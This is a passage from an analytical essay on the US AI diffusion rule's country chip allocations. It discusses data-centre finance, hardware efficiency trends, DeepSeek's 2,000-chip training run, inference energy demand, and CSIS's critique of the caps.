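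Yu also separates owning a data centre from controlling it. A contract can give a foreign cloud company the right to choose the customers and set the prices, even if local investors paid for the building. He cites a study of 46 announced African AI projects, worth $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies kept control of the computing. The diffusion rule's country allocation was similarly limited as a measure of access, because it counted licensed chips in Kenya without measuring whether any Kenyan could use them.

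Two projects are too little evidence for a general theory, and Yu goes too far when he says that legal permission is almost never a serious bottleneck because lawyers and advisers can find a way around it. Once a country had used up its allocation, a better loan contract would not have got it another licence. In Yu's own example, the United Arab Emirates had money and wanted chips, and its government promised to invest in American AI infrastructure as part of a deal for easier access to them. It would hardly have done so if permission were worth little. Yu's argument best fits cases like Kenya, where Microsoft and G42 already had permission and wanted someone to share the risk.

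He advises governments to check whether a project could survive if its forecasts were wrong. The H100 data centre in the example above would do well if it sold 60% of its hours at $4, which would earn about $1.05 billion a year. If it sold 45% at $2.50, it would earn $492 million, $111 million less than its costs even at 7% interest. A lender has to consider both cases before anyone applies for a chip licence.

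### How one limit changes another

If lenders charged 10% interest instead of 7% because they worried about future licences, the H100 data centre would cost nearly $48 million more a year, even in a country that never came near its cap.

The same cap could make a loan safer for a company that already had its chips. If few competitors could import more, it might charge customers higher rents. At $5 an hour instead of $4, a company paying 15% interest could cover its costs by selling 34% of its chips' hours instead of 42%.

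In a country where no lender will finance a large cluster, the size of the cap doesn't affect what gets built. Kenya would still have lacked a guarantor for the Olkaria project if its allocation had been doubled. With a guarantor, Kenya could later have bought enough chips for the cap to become a real concern.

Better chips have a similar effect, because they provide more computing for the same power and money while the cap stays fixed. Gomes cites AI Index figures showing that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year and hardware costs fall by 30% a year. Over the rule's three years, those rates would let each megawatt run about 2.7 times as much computing and each dollar buy 2.9 times as much. A country with enough electricity and money for 36% of its allocation at the start of 2025 could have filled it by waiting until the end of 2027 to buy, but a country that started at 10% would still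 have been below 30%.

Nvidia's chips have improved faster than that average, so the power limit would have loosened even more for a country that waited for Rubin chips, though it would still have needed the money to buy them. Electricity would therefore probably have stopped being the first limit in many middle-income countries during the rule's last year, and finance or demand would usually have replaced it.

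### What DeepSeek's 2,000 chips prove

Soon after BIS published the rule, an article in The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs, argued that the country cap was already pointless. It pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained a model comparable to the world's best on just over 2,000 Nvidia chips. The article concluded that a limit of 50,000 chips did not constrain a country's ability to develop top models.

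The argument holds for a single training run. DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than H100s but the same arithmetic speed, so 2,000 of them come to about 32 million TPP (total processing performance). That is 4% of a country's allocation and slightly more than one owner could have imported in a year without a licence. The article understates its case because it describes the cap as 50,000 A100s, which are much slower.

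Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing over time. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research showing that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, by the end of 2027 a full allocation could have trained a model that would have taken more than a million H100s at the start of 2025. But leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and use them to train better models. The cap would therefore have become less restrictive each year for a country content to match the previous year's models, but not for one trying to catch up with the leaders.

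Like the study of Brazil and Mexico, however, the DeepSeek argument leaves out the computing needed to run a finished model for its users. The IEA estimates that replacing all the world's internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A full allocation of H100s, running constantly, would use about 0.8 terawatt-hours. One country's allocation could therefore handle roughly a fifth of the world's searches as AI queries, which is more than enough to run chatbots for almost any developing country.

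According to the IEA, AI agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A country with 2% of the world's searches would need about a tenth of its 50,000-chip allocation to answer them all with short texts. If each search became a task that used 100 times as much energy, the country would need ten times its allocation. The allocation could therefore be too small for such tasks, even in a country that had trained its model on 2,000 chips.

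The estimate may be too high, since the IEA also finds that the energy used per task has been falling at least tenfold every year. Two more years at that rate would cancel out the hundredfold increase, unless people gave agents more work in response. Not every task would have to run on chips from the country's own allocation, either. The cap would mainly have limited a government that wanted local, unvetted companies to run AI agents for a large population.

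Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. CSIS also thought that China still lacked enough computing power to deploy its models widely. DeepSeek could run short of chips first because it was well funded and had excellent engineers. Most companies in developing countries would have run short of money or customers before they ran short of chips.

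### The right to try later

CSIS's complaint that countries were "not allowed to try" under the rule is about what they might want in future, so low demand in 2025 is a weak answer to it. Indian companies' orders rose from well below one allocation to far above it in 19 months, and a cap based on India's purchases in January 2025 would have been badly out of date by August 2026.

The rule did leave room for ambitious companies, however. By the end of 2025, a national validated end user could have had as many chips as Elon Musk's company xAI had in its data centre, by The Diplomat's count. Buying its full 2027 allowance in H100s at $25,000 each would have cost $8 billion, and a five-year loan at 15% would have required payments of nearly $2.4 billion a year. Very few companies in developing countries could finance a larger purchase, even if the rule allowed it.

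CSIS's argument is stronger for the most advanced models. BIS set the allowances to keep vetted companies about a year behind, and The Diplomat reads the rule as forbidding them to train frontier models even if they found a way to do so with fewer chips. An Indian company with enough money and a better method would have had to stop short of the frontier because of where it was headquartered. That is a real lost opportunity, but it would have affected few countries. CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries, rich ones included, with more than a gigawatt of AI data centres planned.

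BIS could also have raised the caps at one of its planned yearly reviews, which could have given some reassurance to a government drawing up a ten-year AI strategy. But a review might also have left the cap unchanged or lowered it, so a company with a five-year loan could not have relied on an increase.

The review would also have needed to measure demand that the cap itself had discouraged. If lenders turned down a Brazilian cloud company because they doubted it would get licences, the company would not order chips and part of Brazil's allocation would go unused. Officials could then have concluded that Brazil did not need a larger allocation. To avoid that mistake, they would have had to look at refused loans and abandoned plans as well as licensed chips, but BIS's dashboard was designed to show only the licences.
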